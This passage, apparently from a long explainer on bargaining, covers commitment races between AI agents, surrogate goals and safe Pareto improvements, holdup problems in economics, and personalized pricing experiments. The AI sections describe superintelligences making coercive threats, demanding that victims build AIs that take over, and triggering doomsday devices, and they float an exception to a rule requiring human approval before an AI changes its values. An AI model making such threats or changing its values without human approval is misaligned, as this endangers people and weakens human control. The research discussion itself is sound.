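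Kokotajlo finds some hope in defenses that agents learn or inherit. Human evolution and culture have produced many habits that protect people from exploitation, and an AI could acquire similar ones. If enough agents have them, bullying no longer benefits the bully. For example, demanding 90 out of 100 earns more on average than an equal split only if more than five-ninths of people give in and the rest refuse. An AI could also put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good way to bargain.

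Dai was less optimistic, because people often give in to threats, and AIs that learn from people or defer to them might be no better. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most places because governments suppress it. Dai answered that a superintelligence could exploit its victims much further than people can, because people need their victims alive and reasonably content. It could demand that its victims build another AI to serve it and then let that AI take over. Kokotajlo still expected AIs to handle these conflicts better than people do, but kept the problem among his top priorities.

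### A claim that superintelligence can easily solve the problem

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that neither side really needs to hurry. The post considers superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that bargain only by simulating each other. Each can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before simulating the other and stays simple enough for the other to simulate. Each can therefore choose a moderate demand without seeing the other's.

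The post adds a rule to keep small disagreements from becoming disasters. Suppose each side commits to getting 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with x%, then x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), so x = 47. Their demands exceed the pie by 2 points, and together they lose 6 points.

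The further destruction is meant to deter bluffs. Without it, a side could demand 70% in case the other had asked for only 30%, and still keep 49% if the guess was wrong. But the penalty grows quickly. Under the same rule, each side gets 20% if both demand 60%, and nothing if both demand two-thirds. The scheme therefore relies on each side guessing the other's demand well.

The post's author soon became less confident, and on April 13, 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced before committing. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give in to anyone who had become immovable before foreseeing that exception. The exception gets the agent better results against such opponents without encouraging more of them, since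 they didn't know about it. But if agents add it, becoming immovable without foreseeing it is a winning strategy, and the race may start again.

One commenter offered a different reason for optimism, which is that refusing an immovable opponent punishes whoever designed it. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice about programs designed to be immovable. If many unfair bargainers hide behind such opponents, others will learn to suspect all of them. The author thought this explanation might be better than the original one, but was less certain that races end fairly. The argument's remaining claim is that the destruction rule limits the damage when two demands overlap slightly.

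### A delay before commitments bind

Each side could instead commit to 60 unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni explains why they might not. If one side can see that the other's commitment will give way to a high demand, it has a reason to make that demand.

One proposed protocol is meant to solve this with a mandatory delay. The parties publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international registry, that records their order. Each commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, and before the period ends, the party that made it submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. Only the party that published later can make its decision depend on the other's.

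Suppose both sides commit to 60, one a second after the other and without having seen the first commitment. The later party can submit "withdraw if the other commitment stands." It then gets 40 instead of nothing, and the earlier party gets 60. To prevent anyone from announcing early that they will never withdraw, the protocol lets any party who learns a sealed decision before the deadline cancel the commitment it applies to.

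Being first is still worth 20 more than being second, so the delay doesn't end the race to publish, but it does give the loser a safe way out. The loser might not take it, for instance because a reputation for ruthlessness would be useful later. Another rule lets the later party offer the earlier one a better deal if it withdraws, which can repair a poor outcome caused by haste.

The hardest part is getting everyone to use the system. A party can avoid the delay if it can bind itself just as convincingly elsewhere. It could also announce its decision and hire a reliable intermediary to seal and submit it. Others would then believe the announcement, but nobody could prove it and so cancel the commitment.

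### Making failure less costly

Another approach is to accept that some bargains will fail and try to reduce the damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). The parties don't need to agree on what is fair, or even predict how they would otherwise have bargained.

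One example is simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain as before but accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two parties who replace a war over territory with a lottery in which each side has the same chance of winning as it would in the war. If the territory is worth 100, war would destroy 80 of that value, and one side has a 70% chance of winning, then on average war is worth 14 to the stronger side and 6 to the weaker one, while the lottery is worth 70 and 30. Both gain a lot, and the stronger side keeps its advantage, but they have to agree on the probability. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

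A surrogate goal redirects threats toward something unimportant. An AI's owner gives it a new goal, such as preventing the deletion of a worthless file, and makes it as likely to give in to threats against the file as to threats against things the owner really values. If deleting the file is slightly easier for the threatener than doing real damage, the threatener will prefer to threaten the file. If the AI refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, nobody loses anything important. The AI must not become more or less willing to give in, so that the amount threateners can extract stays the same.

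These changes are designed to reduce the harm from failed bargains without changing who gets more. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under a safe Pareto improvement, they still demand 50% and 80%, but when the talks fail, they try to overpower each other without the device. The weaker party in an unequal bargain therefore gets protection from the worst outcomes but no larger share of the deal.

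### When each side would agree

Reducing the harm when both sides commit can leave them worse off, because it encourages them to commit more often. In the game of dividing 100, suppose the sides agree that if both commit to 60, each will get 40, the same as it would have got by giving in. If each still commits 20% of the time, its average rises from 48 to 49.6. But committing is now safe. If the other side waits, a side earns 60 by committing instead of 50, and if the other side commits, it gets 40 whether it commits or waits. Once both sides realize this, they always commit, and each gets 40. With a demand of 90, the same kind of agreement reduces each side's average from 18 to 10.

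For this reason, parties would want evidence that a safety net won't raise the other side's demands. DiGiovanni proposes two tests. Under participation independence, an AI's demands are the same as if the other side had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, they are the same as if the AI had known in advance that the other side would refuse. An AI that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would refuse, passes the first test and fails the second. The sides that always commit in the example above also fail the second test, since they commit more often only because they expect both sides to use the safety net. Researchers have not settled whether the second test is necessary.

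*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when each party would adopt a safe Pareto improvement for its own benefit. The parties choose programs that can read each other. A renegotiation program first works out the result of both sides' default strategies. If that result is bad for both, each program proposes a set of better outcomes, and they choose one that appears in both sets. If the sets don't overlap, the default result stands.

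If a program offers the other side more than it would have got by default, the other side may bargain harder to reach that offer. Each program therefore adds only outcomes that don't improve the other side's result, except that it will raise the other side to the level of that side's least preferred efficient deal, usually the one in which that side gives up everything. The other side has no reason to seek out a conflict if it would end up no better off than by surrendering completely.

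If both sides do this, neither ends up worse off than under complete surrender. In Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, two countries contest land worth 100, and failure to agree leads to a war with an expected loss of 50 for each. The guarantee raises each country's result to at least zero. It is meant for catastrophes like this war, and it does not help in the game where a collision leaves both sides with zero, because complete surrender would be no better.

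The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the parties commit independently, that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, and that each believes the other won't punish it for offering the safety net. DiGiovanni notes that an AI might set its demands by a crude signal, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and treat those who do as easier targets, even though such punishment seems pointless because it would disqualify the punisher from the better outcome. One of the published algorithms also offers its fallback too freely, which leaves it open to exploitation, and DiGiovanni plans to correct it.

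### Replacing the game with a safer copy

In many negotiations, the parties can't read each other's programs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check afterwards and that a court could enforce. In the paper's "token game", the players first promise what they will do in the real game for each combination of slips of paper they might reveal. They then write their choices on the slips and reveal them at the same time.

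*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In one example, two players face a game of Chicken with the payoffs below.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
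| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, which is never lower than v here. The extra value comes from an option that gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second player would normally never use it. In the token game, the second player promises to use that option unless both slips say "dare," and the first pays back enough to produce the amounts in the table. If both slips say "dare," the players choose at random between crashing and swerving, with odds that give each −2 on average.

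The new payoffs are the old ones rescaled, so the players have the same reasons as before for every choice. If they play both games the same way, each player benefits or breaks even in every case. A player who expects to win by daring can therefore agree to the token game as readily as one who expects to swerve. But the mathematics can't guarantee that the players will behave the same way in both games.

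In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's most powerful method, the two sides sell a claim to an outsider. In the division of 100 with a demand of 90, the claim could pay 100 if both sides commit. They would then make the deal after all but hand over the entire 100, so a collision would still leave them with nothing. An outsider who expects them to collide 64% of the time would pay up to 64 for the claim. Splitting that 64 gives each side an extra 32 whether it commits or waits, which raises its average from 18 to 50 without changing its reasons for committing.

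The sale works only if neither side can commit before it, since the sides could otherwise raise the price by making a collision more likely. The outsider must have no influence on how the sides play, and the price has to stay hidden until afterwards so it doesn't reveal what the outsider expects. The sides also need something they can transfer to someone else, which may be difficult when the loss is a war or a carried-out threat.

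Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, with three to nine options per player. Allowing payments in token games made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make the players disagree more about which improvement to choose. Two sides that avoid a fight over the original deal may therefore still have to bargain over how to share the savings.

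DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a conflict left no humans to ask, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, although a narrow exception to the rule would have allowed it. DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) is a guide to testing whether current models endorse such commitments. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group has reported its first such tests and is building a benchmark of how well models reason about safe Pareto improvements, but has very few people for this work.

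## A buyer who invests before the seller names a price

In most of the earlier examples, the $10 existed before anyone made an offer. Often, though, one side, like the baker with the rented shop, must first create part of the surplus, and it may not do so if it expects holdup. The other side's knowledge therefore affects both the size of the surplus and who gets it.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give an early example in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. A printer installs a press for a newspaper publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, just enough to cover $4,000 for the press and $1,500 for running it. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can plead hard times and cut the payment to slightly more than that, which costs the printer almost $2,000 a day. Without another customer nearby,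 the printer would have to accept anything above $2,500, because the press would earn only $1,000 a day elsewhere after running costs.

The printer can also hold up the publisher, who has no other press ready, by inventing breakdowns or maintenance costs. Both sides may spend money to protect themselves, for example on standby equipment or larger stocks. Klein and colleagues thought this could explain why newspapers usually owned their presses. Book publishers, who could wait longer and use a press anywhere in the country, usually didn't.

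Grout's *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (1984) analyzes the same problem between a firm and a union. Suppose a firm that spends x² dollars on equipment earns 20x dollars. It does best by spending $100 to earn $200, for a surplus of $100. If the two sides agree on wages first, a union strong enough to take 75% of the surplus gets $75. If they bargain after the firm has bought the equipment, the union can take 75% of the revenue, and a firm that foresees this spends only $6.25. Revenue is then $50, so the union gets $37.50 and the firm's profit falls from $25 to $6.25.

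A weaker union that takes 25% gains from bargaining late, because it gets $37.50 instead of $25. Grout shows that union power has a critical level, which is 50% in this example. Without binding contracts, shareholders always do worse, and so does a union above that level.

### A seller who knows only the cost

In both examples, each side knows what the investment is worth. *Profiling and Hold-up Risk* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) studies a seller who knows less. The buyer might be a consumer deciding whether to learn a brand's products thoroughly, or a business deciding whether to rebuild its operations around one supplier.

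Suppose a product is worth $4 to the buyer, or $10 if the buyer first invests $3. The seller can produce it for nothing and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Together they can gain $7 if the buyer invests and $4 otherwise.

A seller who sees that the buyer has invested charges $10, which leaves the buyer $3 worse off than if they hadn't invested. The buyer therefore doesn't invest, and the seller charges $4. Holdup hurts the seller too, because a buyer who could count on a price of $6 would invest and pay $6 instead of $4.

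Now suppose the seller knows that the investment costs $3 but can't see whether the buyer has made it. If the seller always charged $4, the buyer would invest, and the seller would then do better to charge $10. But the buyer wouldn't invest if the price were always $10, and the seller would then do better to charge $4. So in equilibrium, the buyer must invest only some of the time, and the seller must vary the price.

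Let p be the probability that the buyer invests. A price of $4 always sells, while a price of $10 sells only if the buyer has invested, so it earns the seller $10p on average. The seller is therefore indifferent between the two prices when p = 0.4. Investing gains the buyer $6 if the price is $4 and nothing if it is $10, so the $3 investment breaks even when the seller charges $4 half the time.

On average, the seller earns $4 and the buyer gets nothing, the same as if the seller could see the investment. The buyer's investments add an average of $2.40 to the product's value, but half of that covers their cost. The other $1.20 is lost because, 30% of the time, the seller asks for $10 from a buyer who hasn't invested and misses a $4 sale.

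### Profiles that are sometimes wrong

Investing usually costs some buyers more than others. Suppose each buyer knows their own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between $1 and $5.

A seller who knows every buyer's cost faces the same calculation as before at each cost level. At each level, 40% of buyers invest, and the seller charges $4 just often enough for them to break even, so buyers again gain nothing on average.

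If the seller knows nothing about individual costs, 40% of buyers still invest, but now they are the ones with costs below $2.60. The seller charges everyone $4 about 43% of the time, which is just often enough for a buyer with a cost of $2.60 to break even and for those with lower costs to gain. The seller still earns $4, so the seller earns no more with full information about costs than with none.

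A profile that is wrong some of the time can do better. Suppose it recommends that the seller offer the low price to a buyer with cost c with probability c/6, and the buyer can't see the recommendation. Every buyer then breaks even by investing. Buyers with a cost of $3 get the low price half the time, and those with a cost of $1 get it one time in six. In equilibrium, buyers with costs up to about $3.26 invest. The seller is willing to follow a low-price recommendation because only 40% of the buyers it applies to have invested, so charging them $10 would earn no more.

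This is the seller's best profile. The table applies Nguyen and Tan's formulas to this example and gives averages over all buyers.

| What the seller learns about costs | Buyers who invest | Seller's average | Buyer's average | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every buyer's cost | 40% | $4.00 | $0.00 | $4.00 |
| Nothing | 40% | $4.00 | $0.32 | $4.32 |
| The best profile for buyers | 40% | $4.00 | $0.80 | $4.80 |
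| A compromise profile | 47% | $4.66 | $0.50 | $5.16 |
| The best profile for the seller | 56% | $5.64 | $0.00 | $5.64 |

The compromise profile leaves both sides better off than if the seller knew nothing. It identifies as accurately as possible which buyers won't invest, which both sides want. Because these buyers account for many of the low-price recommendations, the profile can also recommend the low price for more of the buyers who do invest without giving the seller a reason to ignore the recommendation.

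Among efficient profiles, the ones better for buyers lead to less investment. To let investors keep more, a profile must recommend more often that the seller charge them the low price. But the seller will ignore that recommendation if more than 40% of the buyers it applies to have invested, so some buyers with higher costs have to stop investing.

In this example, the seller's best profile also produces the largest total. If the investment's result is uncertain, the buyers' best profile sometimes produces the largest total instead, because a high price may exceed what the product turns out to be worth to a buyer who invested.

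Companies might therefore limit their own data collection without any law requiring it, but this would not necessarily protect buyers, who get nothing under the profile that is best for the seller. The seller must also keep to the limit after buyers have invested, when it would profit from learning their costs more precisely. Buyers who expect it to collect more data then will be less willing to invest. Nguyen and Tan suggest that a company could bind itself through what it asks customers when they sign up, or that a platform or regulator could limit the data.

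Showing buyers their own profiles before they invest can help or hurt them. If a profile indicated a low price, every buyer who saw it would invest, and the seller would then want to charge $10. Nguyen and Tan show that the seller ends up ignoring the profiles, so the outcome is the same as if the seller knew nothing. In the example, disclosure would raise buyers' average payoff from zero to $0.32 if the seller had designed the profile, but would lower it from $0.80 to $0.32 if someone had designed it to benefit buyers.

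### A buyer who chooses the odds

An investor can also gain an information rent by making the result of the investment uncertain. Condorelli and Szentes (2020), in *Information design in the holdup problem*, study a buyer who chooses the probability of each possible value of a good. The seller sees these probabilities but not the resulting value, and then names a price. Similarly, an employer can see which degree a job applicant chose but may not know how productive it made them.

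Suppose the good can be worth up to $10 to the buyer, who can choose the odds of each value at no cost. If the buyer makes it worth $10 for certain, the seller charges $10 and the buyer gets nothing. If it is equally likely to be worth $5 or $10, a price of $5 always sells and a price of $10 sells half the time, so the seller earns $5 on average either way. At a price of $5, the buyer gains $2.50 on average. The buyer can ensure that price by making the lower value slightly more likely.

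The buyer can do even better by spreading the probability over more values. Condorelli and Szentes derive the best distribution in two steps in the 2016 working-paper version of *Buyer-Optimal Demand and Monopoly Pricing*.

Let π be the most the seller can earn. The chance that the good is worth at least p dollars can't exceed π/p, because otherwise the seller could charge p and earn more than π. The buyer wants high values to be as likely as possible within this limit, so the buyer makes the chance exactly π/p for every p from π to 10. The seller then earns π at any of these prices. Charging π guarantees a sale and is best for the buyer.

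The buyer then chooses π. At a price of π, the buyer's average gain is the integral of π/p from π to 10, which equals π ln(10/π). A higher π makes high values more likely but also raises the price. The gain is greatest when ln(10/π) = 1, so π = 10/e, or about $3.68. The buyer's average gain is then also about $3.68. The price and each side's payoff are all 1/e of the highest possible value.

With these odds, the good is worth at least $5 to the buyer about 74% of the time and the full $10 about 37% of the time. The total gain is $7.36 out of a possible $10. The buyer gives up the other $2.64 to keep the seller uncertain.

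The buyer gains only if the seller knows the odds but not the outcome. A seller who sees the value itself charges that amount, so the buyer gets nothing whatever the odds. If the seller can't see the odds, the price can't respond to them, so the buyer would secretly choose high values. A seller who expects this charges $10, and the buyer again gets nothing. Similarly, Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair offers works only if a predictor can't foresee the random draw.

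A buyer who can create a small chance of a very high value may keep nearly all of the good's average value. Suppose that average can be no more than $2. If the highest possible value is $10, the seller charges about $0.50 and the buyer keeps about $1.50 on average. Raising the highest possible value to $100 lowers the price to about $0.29 and leaves the buyer with about $1.71.

Few real investors can choose their odds so freely. But the buyer in the simplest example gets $2.50 with only two possible values, so much of the protection doesn't require fine control over the odds. In the 2020 version, a sale also remains certain when some odds cost more than others, as long as the cost consistently rises or consistently falls as the possible values become more spread out.

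### Investments that the seller cannot see

When the seller knew that the investment cost $3 but couldn't see whether the buyer had made it, the buyer's information rent only just covered the cost. By contrast, Gul (2001), in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, found that when the seller can make new offers in quick succession, the buyer invests efficiently and the seller gets the whole surplus. In the $4 and $10 example, the buyer would almost always invest and pay about $7 on average.

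A seller whose offer has just failed wants to try a lower price, so buyers who expect price cuts can invest and wait for one. If many buyers hadn't invested, the price would quickly fall toward $4, and every buyer would then want to invest. The seller keeps the price high enough that investors only break even, but does so only when almost all buyers have invested. The seller's inability to stick to a single offer therefore solves the investment problem, but the buyer still gains nothing.

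Stephanie Lau (2008) studied a seller who sees the buyer's investment with some fixed probability and otherwise learns nothing. According to Condorelli and Szentes, Lau found that the outcome is most efficient when that probability is strictly between zero and one.

Suppose that, with probability q, the seller in the $4 and $10 example learns whether the buyer has invested. An informed seller charges $10 if the buyer has invested, so the buyer can gain from investing only when the seller is uninformed. If q is below one-half, the uninformed seller can charge $4 often enough for the buyer to break even on the investment, and the buyer still invests 40% of the time. The seller earns an average of $6.40 when informed and $4 when uninformed, so the overall average is 4 + 2.4q dollars, which approaches $5.20 as q approaches one-half. If q is above one-half, the buyer would lose money by investing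 even if the uninformed seller always charged $4, so the buyer stops investing and the seller earns only $4.

*The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024) shows that a buyer can keep some of the gain from a hidden investment if each further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose the buyer can choose any probability f that the product is worth $10 instead of $4. The table compares three possible costs of choosing f.

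| Cost of investing | Buyer's choice of f | How often the seller charges $4 | Seller's average | Buyer's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3f | 40% | 50% | $4.00 | $0.00 |
| 3f² | 40% | 40% | $4.00 | $0.48 |
| 7.5f² | 40% | 100% | $4.00 | $1.20 |

When the cost is 3f, equal increases in f cost the same. The seller makes the buyer break even on the last increase, so the buyer breaks even on the earlier ones too. When the cost is 3f², the earlier increases cost less than the last, so the buyer profits from them.

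The buyer does even better in the third case, although investing costs more. At a cost of 7.5f², the buyer wouldn't choose more than 40% even if the price were always $4, so the seller can charge $4 without encouraging a larger hidden investment. The outcome is fully efficient. At a cost of 3f², the efficient choice would instead be 100%.

The protection is weaker when a reliable improvement is cheaper than a gamble with the same average result. If the seller always charged a low price, the buyer would choose an investment with a predictable value, and the seller could then charge that full value. Krähmer expects this situation to be more common in mature industries, where companies steadily improve their processes.

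These models all assume that the buyer finishes investing before bargaining begins. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, find that holdup need not cause underinvestment if the parties can keep investing until they agree on terms.

### Contracts, alternatives and privacy

The simplest solution is to agree on a price before the buyer invests. In the $4 and $10 example, any price between $4 and $7 leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be under holdup. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) study such contracts, backed by standard legal remedies for breach.

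Contracts fail when they omit something important or cost too much to enforce. A printer who has promised to charge $5,500 may still do poor work or exaggerate the cost of repairs, and the publisher may struggle to prove it. Klein and colleagues add that a printer could threaten to remove the press even if a court would forbid it, since a short interruption could badly damage a newspaper. Companies therefore also rely on the threat to take future business elsewhere, which works less well when the relationship is about to end. Joint ownership avoids some of these disputes, but an employee with rare skills can still hold up the owner.

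A good alternative protects an investor by limiting how much the other side can take. The second customer reduced the printer's possible loss from $3,000 a day to $2,000. The other side's alternatives can also help an investor when neither side makes a final offer. Suppose a buyer and seller would normally split a $10 value equally, but another customer offers the seller $6. The seller then insists on $6, and the buyer keeps everything above that, including the full benefit of any further investment. *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2004) reports an experiment on this remedy. People invested less than the efficient amount even when the alternative was good enough to affect the bargain. The remedy doesn't work if the seller can make a single final offer, because the seller can then demand the whole $10.

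An investor may prefer to keep their own alternatives private. Goldlücke and Schmitz (2011), in *Investments as Signals of Outside Options*, study a seller who improves a product for a particular buyer and privately knows how much of its value they could realize without that buyer. The seller invests more to appear to have a strong alternative. But some deals fail because the buyer suspects a bluff and offers too little.

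Gul suggested that audits, disclosure rules and privacy rights could encourage investment where bargaining power is hard to shift. In theory, a buyer can benefit greatly from hiding the value from a seller who sees the odds, but hiding the odds as well can leave the buyer with nothing, as happens when better odds are free. *Information control in the hold-up problem* (Nguyen and Tan, 2019) proposes that the parties agree in advance on what one side may learn about the other's investment. This works only if the side that would profit from learning more keeps to the agreement.

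### Whether people hold each other up

Ellingsen and Johannesson tested holdup with business and economics students in Stockholm in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004). An investor could spend 60 Swedish kronor (about $8 at the time) to create 100 kronor. A partner then proposed how to divide the 100 kronor, and the investor accepted or refused. If both care only about money, the partner offers almost nothing, so nobody invests.

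Fourteen of 40 investors paid the 60 kronor. The most common offer was 80 kronor, which repays the investment and divides the remaining 40 equally. But a few partners offered 10 kronor or nothing, and investors lost about 13 kronor on average.

In two other versions, one side could send a written message. In one, the investor could send it with the investment decision, and in the other, the partner could send it before that decision.

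| Who could send a message | People who invested | Average offer | Investor's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 14 of 40 (35%) | 48.6 | −12.9 |
| The investor | 21 of 33 (64%) | 63.3 | −6.4 |
| The partner | 16 of 30 (53%) | 70.0 | 8.8 |

Promises worked better than threats. Ten partners whose investors went ahead had explicitly promised 70 or 80 kronor, and all ten kept their word. Nine investors threatened to refuse anything below a stated amount. Five of their partners offered less anyway, and only one of those five investors refused. One investor who had threatened to refuse anything under 80 accepted 30.

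Inequity aversion, which explains refusals in the ordinary ultimatum game, also explains why these threats were weak. An investor who has spent 60 kronor and accepts 50 ends up 10 behind, while the partner is 50 ahead, a gap of 60. Refusing leaves the investor 60 behind and the partner with nothing, again a gap of 60. Refusal therefore costs the investor 50 kronor without making the outcome more equal. As in the ordinary game, the investor's threshold stays below half of the 100 kronor, too low to recover the 60 spent. However, a partner who dislikes being ahead finds it easier to keep a promise to share.

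The investors may have been too optimistic. Ellingsen and Johannesson calculate that without messages, nobody should invest in equilibrium if more than a quarter of partners are purely selfish, and Fehr and Schmidt had estimated that 30% are. In another experiment, reported in *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson had both sides make demands after the investment. Without messages, few people invested and the sides often failed to coordinate their demands. Messages helped, and investors did at least as well when the other side sent them.

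Sloof (2008), in *Price-setting power vs. private information*, tested with 160 students in Amsterdam whether privacy protects an investor. In one version, a seller could invest an amount I, at a cost of I² points, to raise a good's value to a buyer from 4,000 to 4,000 + 100I points. The buyer then named the price. The seller could instead sell elsewhere for either nothing or 4,000 points, with equal probability.

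If the buyer sees the seller's alternative, the buyer should match it, so the seller gains nothing from investing. If the alternative is private, the buyer can offer nothing and make a deal half the time, or offer 4,000 and always make one. Offering 4,000 is at least as good for the buyer once the seller's investment, I, reaches 40. By investing 40 at a cost of 1,600 points, the seller can therefore expect to receive 4,000 instead of an average of 2,000. The efficient investment is 50, so keeping the alternative private should eliminate most of the underinvestment.

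In the experiment, privacy had no effect on how much people invested, but they invested more when they set the price themselves. Sloof found that a dislike of unequal outcomes could roughly explain the results.

Hiding the investment itself may also prevent the other side from rewarding it. Sloof, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans (2007), in *Does Making Specific Investments Unobservable Boost Investment Incentives?*, found that hiding investments increased them only when fairness and reciprocity gave people little reason to invest. According to Sloof, these motives were weak when investing was expensive.

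## Companies that estimate each person's price or wage limit

Data that can discourage a buyer from investing also affects who gains from an ordinary sale. In personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, a company uses data about a person to set that person's price, often by estimating the most they would pay. Some companies may similarly set workers' pay by estimating the least each person would accept. Personalized pricing is the closest thing in daily life to an ultimatum from a predictor, because a shopper usually sees one price and can only pay it or leave.

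A buyer's reservation point is a maximum price, equal to what the product is worth to them. As in the ultimatum game, the buyer may still refuse a lower price that seems unfair.

### Three buyers and one seller

Suppose a seller with no costs faces three buyers who would pay up to $3, $6 and $9. The best single price is $6, which two of them pay, so the seller earns $12. A price of either $3 or $9 would earn only $9. At $6, the $9 buyer keeps $3 as an information rent, the $6 buyer breaks even and the $3 buyer doesn't buy.

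A seller who knows all three buyers' limits charges $3, $6 and $9 and earns $18. Economists call this perfect price discrimination. It is efficient because the $3 buyer now gets the product too, but the seller takes the whole surplus.

Most sellers don't know each buyer's limit and can only sort buyers into rough groups. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) worked out the possible outcomes for buyers and the seller when the seller charges each group its own price. The buyers' total gain can't be negative, the seller can't earn less than it would from the best single price, and the two sides' combined gains can't exceed what the product is worth to the buyers. Any outcome within those limits is possible under some way of grouping the buyers.

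The table shows four possibilities for a market with many buyers of each kind. The amounts are for every three buyers, one of each kind.

| How the seller can sort buyers | Prices | Seller earns | Buyers keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | $6 | $12 | $3 |
| Each kind separately | $3, $6 and $9 | $18 | $0 |
| The $6 buyers in one group, the rest in another | $6 and $9 | $15 | $0 |
| All $3 buyers with half of the others, and the rest in another group | $3 and $6 | $12 | $6 |

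In the last row, partial information doubles what buyers keep. The first group contains so many $3 buyers that the seller earns as much by charging everyone in it $3 as by charging $6. The $6 and $9 buyers in that group benefit from being mistaken for people with less to spend. In the third row, the seller also has partial information, but the buyers keep nothing and the $3 buyers can't afford the product.

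The grouping that favors buyers is fragile because the seller earns the same from the first group whether it charges $3 or $6, and if it charged $6, buyers would again keep only $3. Putting slightly fewer $6 and $9 buyers in that group would make $3 the more profitable price. A bigger problem is that a seller with detailed data has no reason to sort buyers this way, because it earns no more than it would without any data. In their 2013 working version, Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that holds the data and releases only as much as benefits buyers. Buyers would still have a reason to conceal their limits, since the company would have to randomly assign people with the same limit to different groups. In the example, half of the $9 buyers pay $3 and the other half pay $6.

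### A pricing experiment at a recruiting company

Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested personalized prices at ZipRecruiter, an online company that charges employers a monthly fee to find job applicants. They mainly studied small firms with one to three jobs to fill, which normally paid $99 a month.

In August and September 2015, ZipRecruiter showed each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten monthly prices from $19 to $399, chosen at random. Demand fell little as the price rose. Doubling the fee from $99 to $199 reduced the share who subscribed from 24% to 18%.

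Customers had already answered questions about their location, the kind of job and the benefits they offered. Dubé and Misra used these answers to estimate how price affected each customer's chance of subscribing, and then calculated the most profitable prices. Serving an extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue is nearly the same as profit. The table gives the predicted averages per prospective customer, including those who don't subscribe.

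| Pricing | Range of prices | Revenue | Customer's surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalized | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalized, with a $499 cap | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

ZipRecruiter's personalized prices raised its predicted profit by 19% and lowered customers' total surplus by 25%. Customers lost about $24 each on average, while the company gained less than $8 per customer, so the two sides together were worse off. Charging each customer exactly their limit, known as perfect price discrimination, would have increased their combined total, but ZipRecruiter's estimates were much too rough for that. It earned only about 30% of what it could have earned by knowing every customer's limit. With prices capped at $499, profit rose by 8% and customers' surplus fell by only 2%.

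About 63% of customers would have paid less under personalized pricing than under a single price of $327. Smaller companies with part-time jobs were the most likely to pay less, and larger ones with full-time jobs and good benefits were the most likely to pay more. Personalized pricing therefore did better than the $327 price under welfare measures that give extra weight to customers with little surplus.

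The result depends heavily on that comparison. ZipRecruiter was charging $99 when the study began. Dubé and Misra chose $327 for the comparison because they expected the company to discover eventually that it was charging too little. It did raise its price, but to $249. Compared with charging everyone $249, the capped personalized prices reduced customers' surplus by 11%. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, cites the study as evidence that over 60% of individual consumers pay less under personalization. But the customers were businesses, and every personalized price was higher than the original $99.

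A second experiment, in October and November 2015, tested the predictions on new customers. ZipRecruiter randomly offered them $99, $249 or a personalized price of no more than $499, and earned $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59 per prospective customer, respectively. The personalized prices earned 10% more than charging everyone $249, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069).

The experiments measured revenue directly, but the figures for customers' surplus come from the demand model. About a quarter of the uncapped prices were above $399, the highest price tested, so the estimated 25% loss rests partly on guesses about how customers would react to higher prices. The estimates with the cap are more reliable.

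ZipRecruiter's managers set the cap partly because they feared that higher prices would create ill will. A customer who values the service at $2,000 a month may refuse to pay $1,500 after learning that others pay $150. Proposers in the laboratory offer more than a cent because they face the same risk of refusal.

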